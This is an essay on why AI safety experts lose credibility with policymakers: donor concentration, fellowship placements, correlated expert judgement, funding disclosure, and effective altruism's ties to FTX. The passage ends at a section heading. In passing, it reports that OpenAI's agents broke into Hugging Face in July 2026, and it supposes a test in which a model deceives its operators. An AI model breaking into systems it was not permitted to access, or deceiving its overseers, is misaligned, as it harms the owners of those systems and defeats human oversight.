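# Why AI safety experts lose credibility with policymakers

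## What credibility with governments consists of

Since about 2022, people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have advised governments in Washington, London, Brussels and elsewhere. Over the same years, critics have said that these experts depend on a handful of donors, that many belong to effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good), that their warnings help large AI companies, and that they have taken a side in party politics. Critics also say that the experts' predictions have failed and that their arguments fall short of what governments normally accept as evidence. Each complaint is a theory about why a policymaker, meaning an elected official, appointee, civil servant or legislative aide who shapes law or government action, would stop believing them. Testing these theories requires some idea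 of what that belief consists of and how to tell when it has been lost.

### Who the experts are

An AI safety expert is a researcher, analyst or advocate whose main claim on policymakers' attention is knowledge of severe risks from advanced AI. The gravest is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. This definition excludes most people who work on AI, as well as politicians who repeat the warnings. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes a wider "AI community" that includes engineers, students, campaigners and some technology workers. Much of that community's politics concerned autonomous weapons and military contracts.

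Academics mostly reach governments through open letters and official panels. More than 8,000 people signed a letter on safe and beneficial AI that came out of a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and the European Commission later put 52 people from universities, companies and civil society on a High-Level Expert Group. Analysts at nonprofits answer public consultations and book meetings with aides. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes how its writer helped the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, respond to a federal agency's request for comments, then began to wonder how policymakers would react to such ideas. The vast majority of the AI governance people the writer asked had never talked to a congressional staffer.

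Staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have their employer's introductions to policymakers but also bring its interests. Former staff keep the inside knowledge but lose the introductions, so they tend to go through journalists, open letters and hearings. Other experts work inside government, at bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. *Rethinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) argues that experts inside a government may get closer to decisions than outsiders do and can still act independently. Legislators can also invite experts themselves. In 2023 the US Senate held nine events on AI for senators and staff only, and Wagstaff (2025) lists "risks and doomsday scenarios" among the topics.

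Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and which produced some 750 reports in 23 years under a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators. Now that the office is gone, an aide who hears that AI might end humanity has few neutral places to check the claim, and will often end up judging the person who makes it.

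### Competence, honesty and goodwill

Credibility is a listener's belief that a source is competent, honest and not serving a hidden interest. Research on persuasion has long divided it into much the same parts. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) calls them expertise, integrity and benevolence, and traces the division back to Aristotle, who wanted a speaker to have practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will.

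These parts can fail separately, though not symmetrically. Hendriks and colleagues had 137 people, mostly young German graduates, read short descriptions of fictional authors in neurology and rate them on seven-point scales, where higher is better. Three of the descriptions were unflattering:

| Description of the author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student in the third semester | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |
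| Researcher whom colleagues reported for withholding contrary findings | 4.75 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Researcher facing accusations of releasing a drug for profit without enough testing | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |

Readers thought the student underqualified but still fairly honest. The researcher with the profit motive was rated poorly on everything. His integrity score matched that of the man who hid data, and his expertise score was more than a point below the 5.91 given to a neurologist who held the same job but whose stated goal was to help patients. Suspicion about motive lowers the other ratings in a way that doubt about knowledge does not. This matters here because the complaints about donors, effective altruism and AI companies all concern motive. However, the experiment doesn't cleanly test the effect of motive, because the researcher was also described as skimping on safety checks, which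 is bad conduct whatever the reason. The participants were also not policymakers.

The general public also usually rates scientists' competence above their benevolence and integrity, according to research reviewed in *‘Follow the science’*, an article on trust during the coronavirus pandemic. In the German surveys used in *An anchor in troubled times*, 71% of respondents in November 2020 agreed that scientists deserve trust because they are experts, but only 45% agreed that they deserve it because they do research in the public interest. On the questionnaire, the corresponding reason for distrust was that scientists depend strongly on whoever funds their research.

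The gap between perceived competence and trustworthiness is wider for AI scientists than for scientists in general. In February 2025, Walter, Ophir and colleagues found in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* that US adults rated AI scientists 3.65 out of 5 for competence and 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.91 and 3.56 for scientists in general. Respondents may well have been thinking of the people who build AI rather than the people who warn about it. It is unknown whether policymakers distinguish between the two groups more carefully.

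### Relevance and fair process

An adviser can have all three qualities and still have no influence on policy. The best-known finding on this comes from environmental policy. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) concluded that efforts to inform decisions with science are more likely to work when the information is salient, credible and legitimate at once. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark et al., 2002) had set out these terms, using cases from water management, farm research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. Advice is salient if it bears on a choice the decision maker faces and arrives in time. It is credible if it meets standards of scientific plausibility and comes from a source the listener trusts. It is legitimate if the listener regards the process that produced it as unbiased and fair to the people the advice affects.

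Each quality has a minimum level, and exceeding it on one does not make up for falling short on another. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions that the parties to the biodiversity convention were not asking. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took great care over peer review in its early years, but developing countries still objected that too few of their scientists took part. Suspicion of a hidden interest affects two of these qualities, because it makes a listener doubt both the finding and the process that led to it.

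Two of the group's observations fit AI safety closely. Listeners who cannot assess the science judge it "by proxy", looking at who took part, which organisations backed the work, and whether "interests" decided the result. They are also more likely to believe a source that others already believe, which suggests that a reputation could collapse faster than the evidence against it accumulates. Working closely with politicians makes experts' advice more relevant but also makes it look political. An AI safety group that helps to draft a bill makes this trade-off, even if unintentionally.

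In *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a report for the British Academy, Oliver and Pearce treat perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy as the factors that determine whether governments use evidence. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015) call these concepts hazy and note that evaluators rarely apply them systematically. The concepts are probably safer to use as a list of ways advice can fail than as a theory that predicts when it will.

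### Cross's five conditions

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging claims, and a policy aim. Drawing on earlier studies, Cross set out five groups of conditions under which such networks persuade governments. In 2020, Belfield assessed AI researchers against each group. He worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he belonged to the community he was assessing.

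1. **Uncertainty.** Governments listen when an issue is new or complex and politically prominent, or when they are unhappy with past policy. Belfield thought AI qualified, though the sense of crisis might fade.
2. **Access.** The experts can reach top decision makers and can anticipate what other actors will want. Belfield judged access to be good and likely to stay so.
3. **Timing.** Experts do better when they set the opening terms of a debate, or work on its technical stages, than when they contest the final decision. AI researchers had started early, with open letters and published principles. Belfield expected the terms to harden.
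4. **Coalition.** The experts are more united and surer of their aims than their rivals, and share high professional standing. Belfield rated AI researchers fairly cohesive and left open whether that would last.
5. **Fit with the policy field.** Respected numbers exist, the subject is a natural system more than a social one, and the experts' goals sit comfortably with existing institutions. Belfield pointed to measured bias and error rates in machine learning. On autonomous weapons he conceded that data about humanitarian harm would be missing until somebody deployed them.

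The concession about weapons applies even more to existential risk, where the decisive data would arrive together with the catastrophe. Overall, Belfield expected that the window for influence might shrink as AI became less novel and more political, but was unlikely to close. The LessWrong post *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, whose author had found staff unusually open-minded, raises a similar possibility, that the subject "ends up getting polarized".

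Cross added internal cohesion to the list, which she attributes to selective entry and training, frequent meetings, shared professional norms and a common culture. AI safety has no licence or standard training, and prominent AI researchers publicly dispute whether extinction is a serious possibility. Cross expects any group of experts to have a harder time when another group offers conflicting evidence. The field does have a strong common culture, which Cross would count as a strength, but much of that culture came from effective altruism, so the field can look like a clique to outsiders.

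### Influence, public opinion and being right

Influence is an effect on decisions, and people can have it without being credible. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes successes of this sort partly to bargaining power, since AI specialists were scarce and could leave. Google's managers could therefore have given way without finding the letter persuasive.

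The public can also worry about AI without trusting AI experts. In the survey by Walter and colleagues, AI scientists scored worst, at 2.33 out of 5, on the item about unintended consequences. People who fear AI may trust its experts less because of that fear.

Being right does not bring credibility either. The scientists who said a microbe caused cholera were right, but Cross recalls that others long blamed foul vapours, and that governments adopted international sanitary rules only after a consensus formed in the late 1890s.

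### What counts as evidence of lost credibility

Statements by officials are the most plentiful evidence of credibility and the easiest to produce. They are often aimed partly at supporters and donors, and a minister who mocks a warning in public may later ask for a briefing on it. Collecting statements in bulk helps only a little. *What Washington Says About AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) used one language model to research the public statements of every member of Congress and another to score them for concern about existential risk. It describes the result as subjective and noisy.

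Hiring or removing an expert is better evidence of what officials think of that expert than their words are, because officials risk more by acting than by speaking. But new governments routinely replace their predecessors' advisers, and the official reason for a dismissal may not be the real one. Legislators risk even more when they vote, but a bill combines many provisions, and party discipline, lobbying and local jobs also influence votes, so a legislator who fully believes the experts can still vote against them.

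Surveys could measure whose advice policymakers believe, but very few do. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), conducted by YouGov, found that only 23% of British members of Parliament felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. The sample was 108 members, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023), and the figure in that headline measures trust in regulators, not in experts. Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid for AI* (2026) reported a poll of US congressional aides in which 57% favoured combining federal and state rules. That result shows the aides' views on policy, but not whose advice they believe.

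Experiments can isolate a cause, and at least one has been run with real legislators. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) tested how US state legislators responded to different ways of presenting AI, and found narratives about its effects just as persuasive as expert information. That should worry anyone who relies on technical authority alone. But the experiment compared kinds of message, so it cannot show what happens when the same message comes from someone with a damaged reputation.

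Because the evidence is patchy, the most convincing case of lost credibility would be one where officials' statements changed at the same time as their decisions that required sacrifices, and no election or change of government could explain both changes.

In December 2025, three in four Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could threaten humanity. By late 2026, US lawmakers of both parties were repeating warnings of extinction, and Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) described bipartisan pressure for rules. President Trump, however, calls the risks a "hoax" and efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). His administration is quietly split over whether to rein in the technology, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House*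 (2026). It is unclear why the people who first gave the warning are still so easy to dismiss when it has persuaded so many others.

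## Dependence on a few philanthropic donors

Most of the philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. A senator might hear a warning from a witness, look for a second opinion from a think tank, and then ask an aide, without knowing that the couple's money helps pay all three. A senator who finds out later has a reason to doubt the warning, regardless of its content.

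### From the donor to the congressional office

Moskovitz and Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, chooses where most of the money goes. Its grants support research groups, think tanks, and fellowships that pay people to work inside Congress and federal agencies. US law has let nonprofits fund such positions since 1970.

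In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon traced this route in the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Its last stage was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The three senators leading AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for two congressional committees and for the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

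The think tanks received much larger sums. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million more in 2021. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that has advised the US government for decades, got $15.5 million in two months of 2023, to spend at its chief executive's discretion.

Supporters and critics of the network both told Politico that it grew because so few staff in Washington understood the technology. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said he hoped such programmes would one day be unnecessary.

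### How much of the field one grantmaker pays for

The sums have since grown. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation.

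The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares the main donors. Its figures are often best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
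| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| All others listed | about $29 million | about $50 million |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concentration is better judged by whether anyone could replace the main funder if it stopped giving, and that often nobody could.

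Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). It can also recommend applicants for AI funding to more than 20 other philanthropists, but each gives "far less" than Coefficient Giving, according to a call for proposals that Granted AI reproduces. Adding donors under the same adviser would do little to make the field more independent, because the same staff would still pick the recipients.

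The fall in Coefficient Giving's share also has a drawback. Much of the new money will probably come from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a big stake in the company that many of these experts are supposed to scrutinise. According to Manifund (2026), a platform for funding such projects, the foundation had still not published a list of its planned grants for "AI resilience" by 1 November.

### What Politico documented and what it inferred

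The grants, salaries and placements are documented, as are personal ties between the grantmaker and AI companies. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board. Bordelon also obtained an email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI. Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional aides of both parties had seen the plan, and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. Whatever the reason for it, such a request looks terrible once a reporter obtains it. RAND confirmed the email and said the draft was not final.

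There is much less evidence that all this has skewed policy. Photographs show two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI, and Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would help draft legislation. But Politico did not identify a provision that a fellow had written against the senator's wishes. One of the fellows worked mainly on biotechnology, according to the senator's office, and another had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Critics nonetheless saw a conflict of interest in the arrangement itself. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had a stake. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

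Those named denied that money had bought conclusions. Open Philanthropy said it was not actively involved in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its fears. Zwetsloot said Horizon neither screened applicants for belief in long-term risk nor steered them to particular offices. A document from August 2022 makes the screening question less clear. It said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy, its first funder. RAND and CSET both said that donors had no control over their findings.

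Policymakers did not react as if they had been deceived. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow full-time. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". In a December follow-up, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. VentureBeat noted that by January members of Congress were questioning a possible research partnership between RAND and the federal standards agency, NIST. This was the closest officials came to penalizing anyone in the episode, although it may have had as much to do with how NIST picks partners as with who funds RAND. VentureBeat also spoke to Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon whose company took no philanthropic money. He said that officials had been tracking AI risks long before effective altruists came to Washington, and that anyone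 who thought they were being duped was wrong.

### "Propaganda money"

Two years later, the charge came from President Trump's White House adviser on AI, David Sacks, who argued in November 2025 that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) sets out his argument. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and traced more than $1 billion to a handful of donors. The donors included Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

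The poll is not enough to support that claim. China and the United States differ in censorship, recent economic growth and many other things that affect how people answer such a question. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which published these Ipsos survey figures, put Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, and neither country is a centre of AI safety philanthropy. It also reported that the American figure had risen by four points since 2022, while the supposed propaganda was expanding. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also told Roytburg that people mostly fear cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what the billionaires talk about.

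Donors still fund efforts to persuade. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was paying for news coverage of AI. By then the suspicion had also shifted from one billionaire to one company, Anthropic. A Washington Examiner investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), questioned whether the groups were independent, because allies of Anthropic were backing them.

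Four days after the Examiner's story, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, partly for working with RAND. It objected to RAND because more than half of RAND's money comes from the federal government. In 2023, RAND had drawn suspicion for taking a private donor's grants. Some critics will object to any source of funds, so an expert who diversifies their funding to satisfy them will probably fail.

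### Why agreement among grantees counts for less

A stronger version of the complaint doesn't require anyone to be corrupt. Policymakers who don't assess the arguments directly often go by how many experts agree, and twenty seem much more persuasive than one. But twenty experts selected by the same grantmaker may share its blind spots, in which case their agreement is partly a result of how they were selected.

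Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much this matters in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity, each with the same typical error, and let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors. If *r* is 0, one expert's mistake gives no hint about another's. If *r* is 1, they all make the same mistake. When the variance of a single estimate is *v*, the variance of the average of all *n* is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Fully independent experts, *m* of them, would produce an average with variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

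effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 20 experts and *r* = 0.5, the effective number of independent experts is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. With *r* = 0.1 it is 20/2.9, or about 6.9. Even a mild correlation removes most of the value of a long list of signatures. Adding names hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.5, going from 20 experts to 100 raises it only to 1.98, far less than adding one well-informed outsider would.

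Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety experts, so neither figure is an estimate of the real field. Factors other than a common funder would also raise *r*. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a community whose early ideas came largely from two small institutes, and which shares a culture, a blog and close ties to its donors. Its members would probably make similar mistakes even if each were financially independent. The same arithmetic applies to the other side, so twenty economists on retainer to AI companies do not provide twenty independent opinions in favor of leaving the companies alone.

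The formula works only if errors are equally likely to fall on either side of the truth. A grantmaker who mostly funds people already worried about AI will collect estimates that lean towards worry, and averaging cannot remove a bias they all share. This problem does not affect evidence that a listener can check. If a research group publishes a test in which a model deceives its operators, and a sceptical laboratory repeats it, it does not matter how many experts believed the result beforehand.

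### What happens when people learn who paid

Medicine has the best experiments on this, because drug companies pay for so much of its research. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American internists, of whom 269 replied. The summaries varied in the quality of the trial (high, medium or low) and the funder named (a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or none stated).

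The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they also marked trials down for industry funding. Compared with no funding statement, industry funding cut the odds of a higher rating for rigour by 37%, for confidence in the results by 29%, and for willingness to prescribe the drug by 32%. Compared with government funding, it cut the odds of a higher rating for willingness to prescribe by about half. The penalty was similar at every level of quality, which suggests that careful work will not protect researchers from suspicion about money.

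It is unclear how far this finding applies to Congress. The doctors were judging a company's trial of its own product, and Moskovitz is not selling AI safety. Policymakers might treat his foundation more like the government agency in the experiment than like the drug company, at least until they hear about the Anthropic shares. Doctors can also read a trial for themselves, whereas congressional aides may rely more on who is behind the research. There is some evidence that officials judge research by its source. In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2017), Carey Doberstein gave Canadian civil servants policy research under randomly varied affiliations, and they found the same kind of material more credible when it seemed to come from a university than from a think tank or an advocacy group. That experiment varied who wrote the research and did not mention donors. It would be cheap to test the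 effect of donors directly by showing legislators the same AI warning with different funding statements.

Disclosure, the remedy that Skaggs wanted, can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was high. Those advisers exaggerated more when the listener knew about the incentive, perhaps because they expected the listener to discount their advice or felt that they had given fair warning. Listeners discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Experts should still say who funds them, because otherwise a journalist will say it first, but disclosure does not make their advice independent.

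### The Center for AI Policy

Concentrated funding also affects which warnings policymakers hear. The Center for AI Policy was a small Washington group that lobbied openly for strict laws against catastrophic AI risk, including licences for the most advanced systems. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. It ran out of money and closed in 2025.

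The group had received grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, but Open Philanthropy and the other large grantmakers had not funded it. That may have been sound judgement. Former staff concede that the group hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members to disagreements about strategy. Funders also had a serious reason to be wary of lobbying in general, because a clumsy campaign can turn an issue partisan, which is more harmful than a failed research paper.

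The group's executive director complains that the big AI safety funders used no written scoring criteria for most governance grants, so he couldn't tell how many meetings, amendments or press mentions would have been enough. A few refusals from grantmakers who have similar backgrounds and talk to one another were enough to end the only group of its kind, because it had no large pool of comparable donors to try next. Its former staff estimate that US AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate, and they blame grantmakers' academic tastes.

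The closure is therefore evidence against the idea that donors control the lobbying, since the largest donor declined to fund one of the bluntest lobbyists on its own side. But it supports the worry that donors influence which experts policymakers hear from, because the experts who remained in front of Congress were disproportionately those whose style suited a handful of programme officers.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

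In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit from Elon Musk to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised its plan to turn itself into a more conventional company. NBC News counted at least seven of them. Musk was suing over the same plan, and OpenAI wanted to know, among other things, whether he was secretly funding its critics.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the small advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand that covered his private messages with California legislators. He said Musk had not funded Encode. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit, and that it was reasonable to ask who was behind the group. The question had some basis, since Musk had given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a demand. But demanding correspondence with lawmakers went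 well beyond asking who the donors were, and Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

A group with three employees can lose weeks to answering a subpoena even if it has nothing to hide. The episode also suggests that opponents can benefit from suspicion about a group's funding before anyone has confirmed it.

### The replies

Defenders of the field point out that concentrated or hidden funding is normal in Washington. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both noted that other organisations, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), a Quincy Institute study of the 50 leading US foreign policy think tanks, found that 18 disclosed nothing about their donors. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, published most of its grants, which allowed reporters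 to add them up. This is a fair defence of the field's character, but agreement among twenty experts with correlated errors is no stronger as evidence when other fields have the same problem.

They also say that industry spends far more on politics, which is true of lobbying and elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 to oppose strict AI rules. Meta had put $65 million into its own election groups by February 2026, on top of the roughly $26 million it spent on federal lobbying in 2025, some of it on subjects other than AI. A rough estimate from 2025 put all direct lobbying by AI safety groups at around $20 million a year. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. The donation narrowed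 the gap, but money from an AI company tends to create new suspicion.

The comparison reverses if it includes research funding. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for 2026 is several times what those election groups had raised by early in the year. Most of that $1 billion pays for laboratories, salaries and computing, and it would be wrong to call it lobbying. But critics have some reason to count it, because experts rely on research when they testify at hearings.

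The accusation of greed is the weakest part of the case. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. The Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that some of Coefficient Giving's future gains would buy mosquito nets. Giving the profits away removes the personal motive but leaves an institutional one, because the grantmaker and everyone it supports will have more to spend if AI companies do well.

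That dependence is about to grow. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee that OpenAI brought in after its own agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026.

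However, Moskovitz's funding has not stopped at least one grantee from criticizing a company he invested in. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. In November 2026, just before Anthropic's share listing, it published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, which accuses the company of a "reckless attempt to build recursively self-improving AI".

Adelstein replied to Sacks that a risk does not become less real because some wealthy people believe in it. That is correct, and it would be a sufficient answer for anyone who could examine the risk directly. Most policymakers can't, so for them the source of a speaker's funding is relevant but weak evidence about the speaker, though not about whether AI is dangerous.

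## Effective altruism and the collapse of FTX

Moskovitz and Tuna came to AI safety through effective altruism (EA). So did Sam Bankman-Fried, who for most of 2022 looked likely to become the field's next major donor. His crypto exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Unlike doubts about a donor, doubts about EA can attach to an expert who never took money from anyone in the movement, because they concern the expert's beliefs and friends.

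### From malaria nets to AI

Effective altruism began in Oxford. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). The careers service 80,000 Hours followed in 2011. In February 2012 Ord, MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. Malaria bed nets were the standard example of a good donation.

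Effective altruism's method always allowed for the later turn to AI, though Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* (2024) treats that turn as a trick played on people who had signed up to help the poor. Effective altruists pick causes by how important, neglected, and tractable a problem is. In the early 2010s, the risk of AI causing human extinction looked enormously important, and hardly anyone was working on it.

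Many of them also accept longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If 100 trillion people might live later, the figure is about 100 million, more than any plausible number of bed nets could save. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object that the probabilities in such sums are personal judgements and that present concerns always lose out in them. Many people who fear AI don't need the argument, though, because a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next few decades would be reason enough to act for the sake of people already alive.

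Most of Coefficient Giving's money now goes to AI. Of the roughly $840 million it granted in 2025, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI, and about $150 million went to global health, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026).

### Who belongs

No one has a good count of how many AI safety experts are effective altruists, and the movement has no membership roll. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, probably the two most eminent scientists to warn of extinction, reached that view only after careers in machine learning. By contrast, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism.

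Some people also drop the effective altruism (EA) label but keep doing the same work. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves only "people working on AI safety". MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, acknowledges that some people regard EA as a legacy movement.

Some people who distance themselves from effective altruism are sincere, since people do change their minds about movements they joined at 20, but the distancing can still look evasive. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy. A policymaker who learns of the marriage after hearing the denial may be more bothered by the denial than they would have been by membership in the movement.

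### Bankman-Fried's money

According to *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), Bankman-Fried had lunch with MacAskill in 2012, while still a student, and MacAskill became his moral adviser. MacAskill encouraged him to "earn to give", which means taking a lucrative job and donating the proceeds. Bankman-Fried went into trading, founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017, and started FTX in 2019.

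FTX's charitable arm opened its Future Fund in February 2022 with Beckstead in charge and MacAskill as an adviser. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion. By autumn it had committed about $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other large threats. In September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its staff's estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

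The staff resigned on 10 November, warning that they would probably be unable to honour many grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Lawyers for the bankrupt estate then began recovering what they could for customers.

| Recipient | Money from FTX or its affiliates | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $500 million (investment, 2022) | The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion |
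| Effective Ventures, parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism | $26.8 million | Repaid all of it in a settlement |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | The estate went to court in 2023 to obtain records |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Said within weeks that it would give the money back |

The investment in Anthropic was much larger than the grants, and it made a profit for the customers whose money Bankman-Fried had taken. The grants did more harm to safety groups, some of which had hired people or signed leases because they were counting on the money.

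Bankman-Fried was also among the largest political donors of the 2022 midterms. He gave about $40 million openly, nearly all of it to Democrats, and later said he had given Republicans a similar amount through channels that hid his name. Prosecutors estimated that more than $100 million of customers' money went to political spending. Most of his political spending had little to do with AI. The clearest exception was the support for Carrick Flynn, an AI governance researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon. A campaign group that Bankman-Fried financed spent more than $10 million supporting him in the Democratic primary, but Flynn lost badly.

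### How a fraud might taint other people

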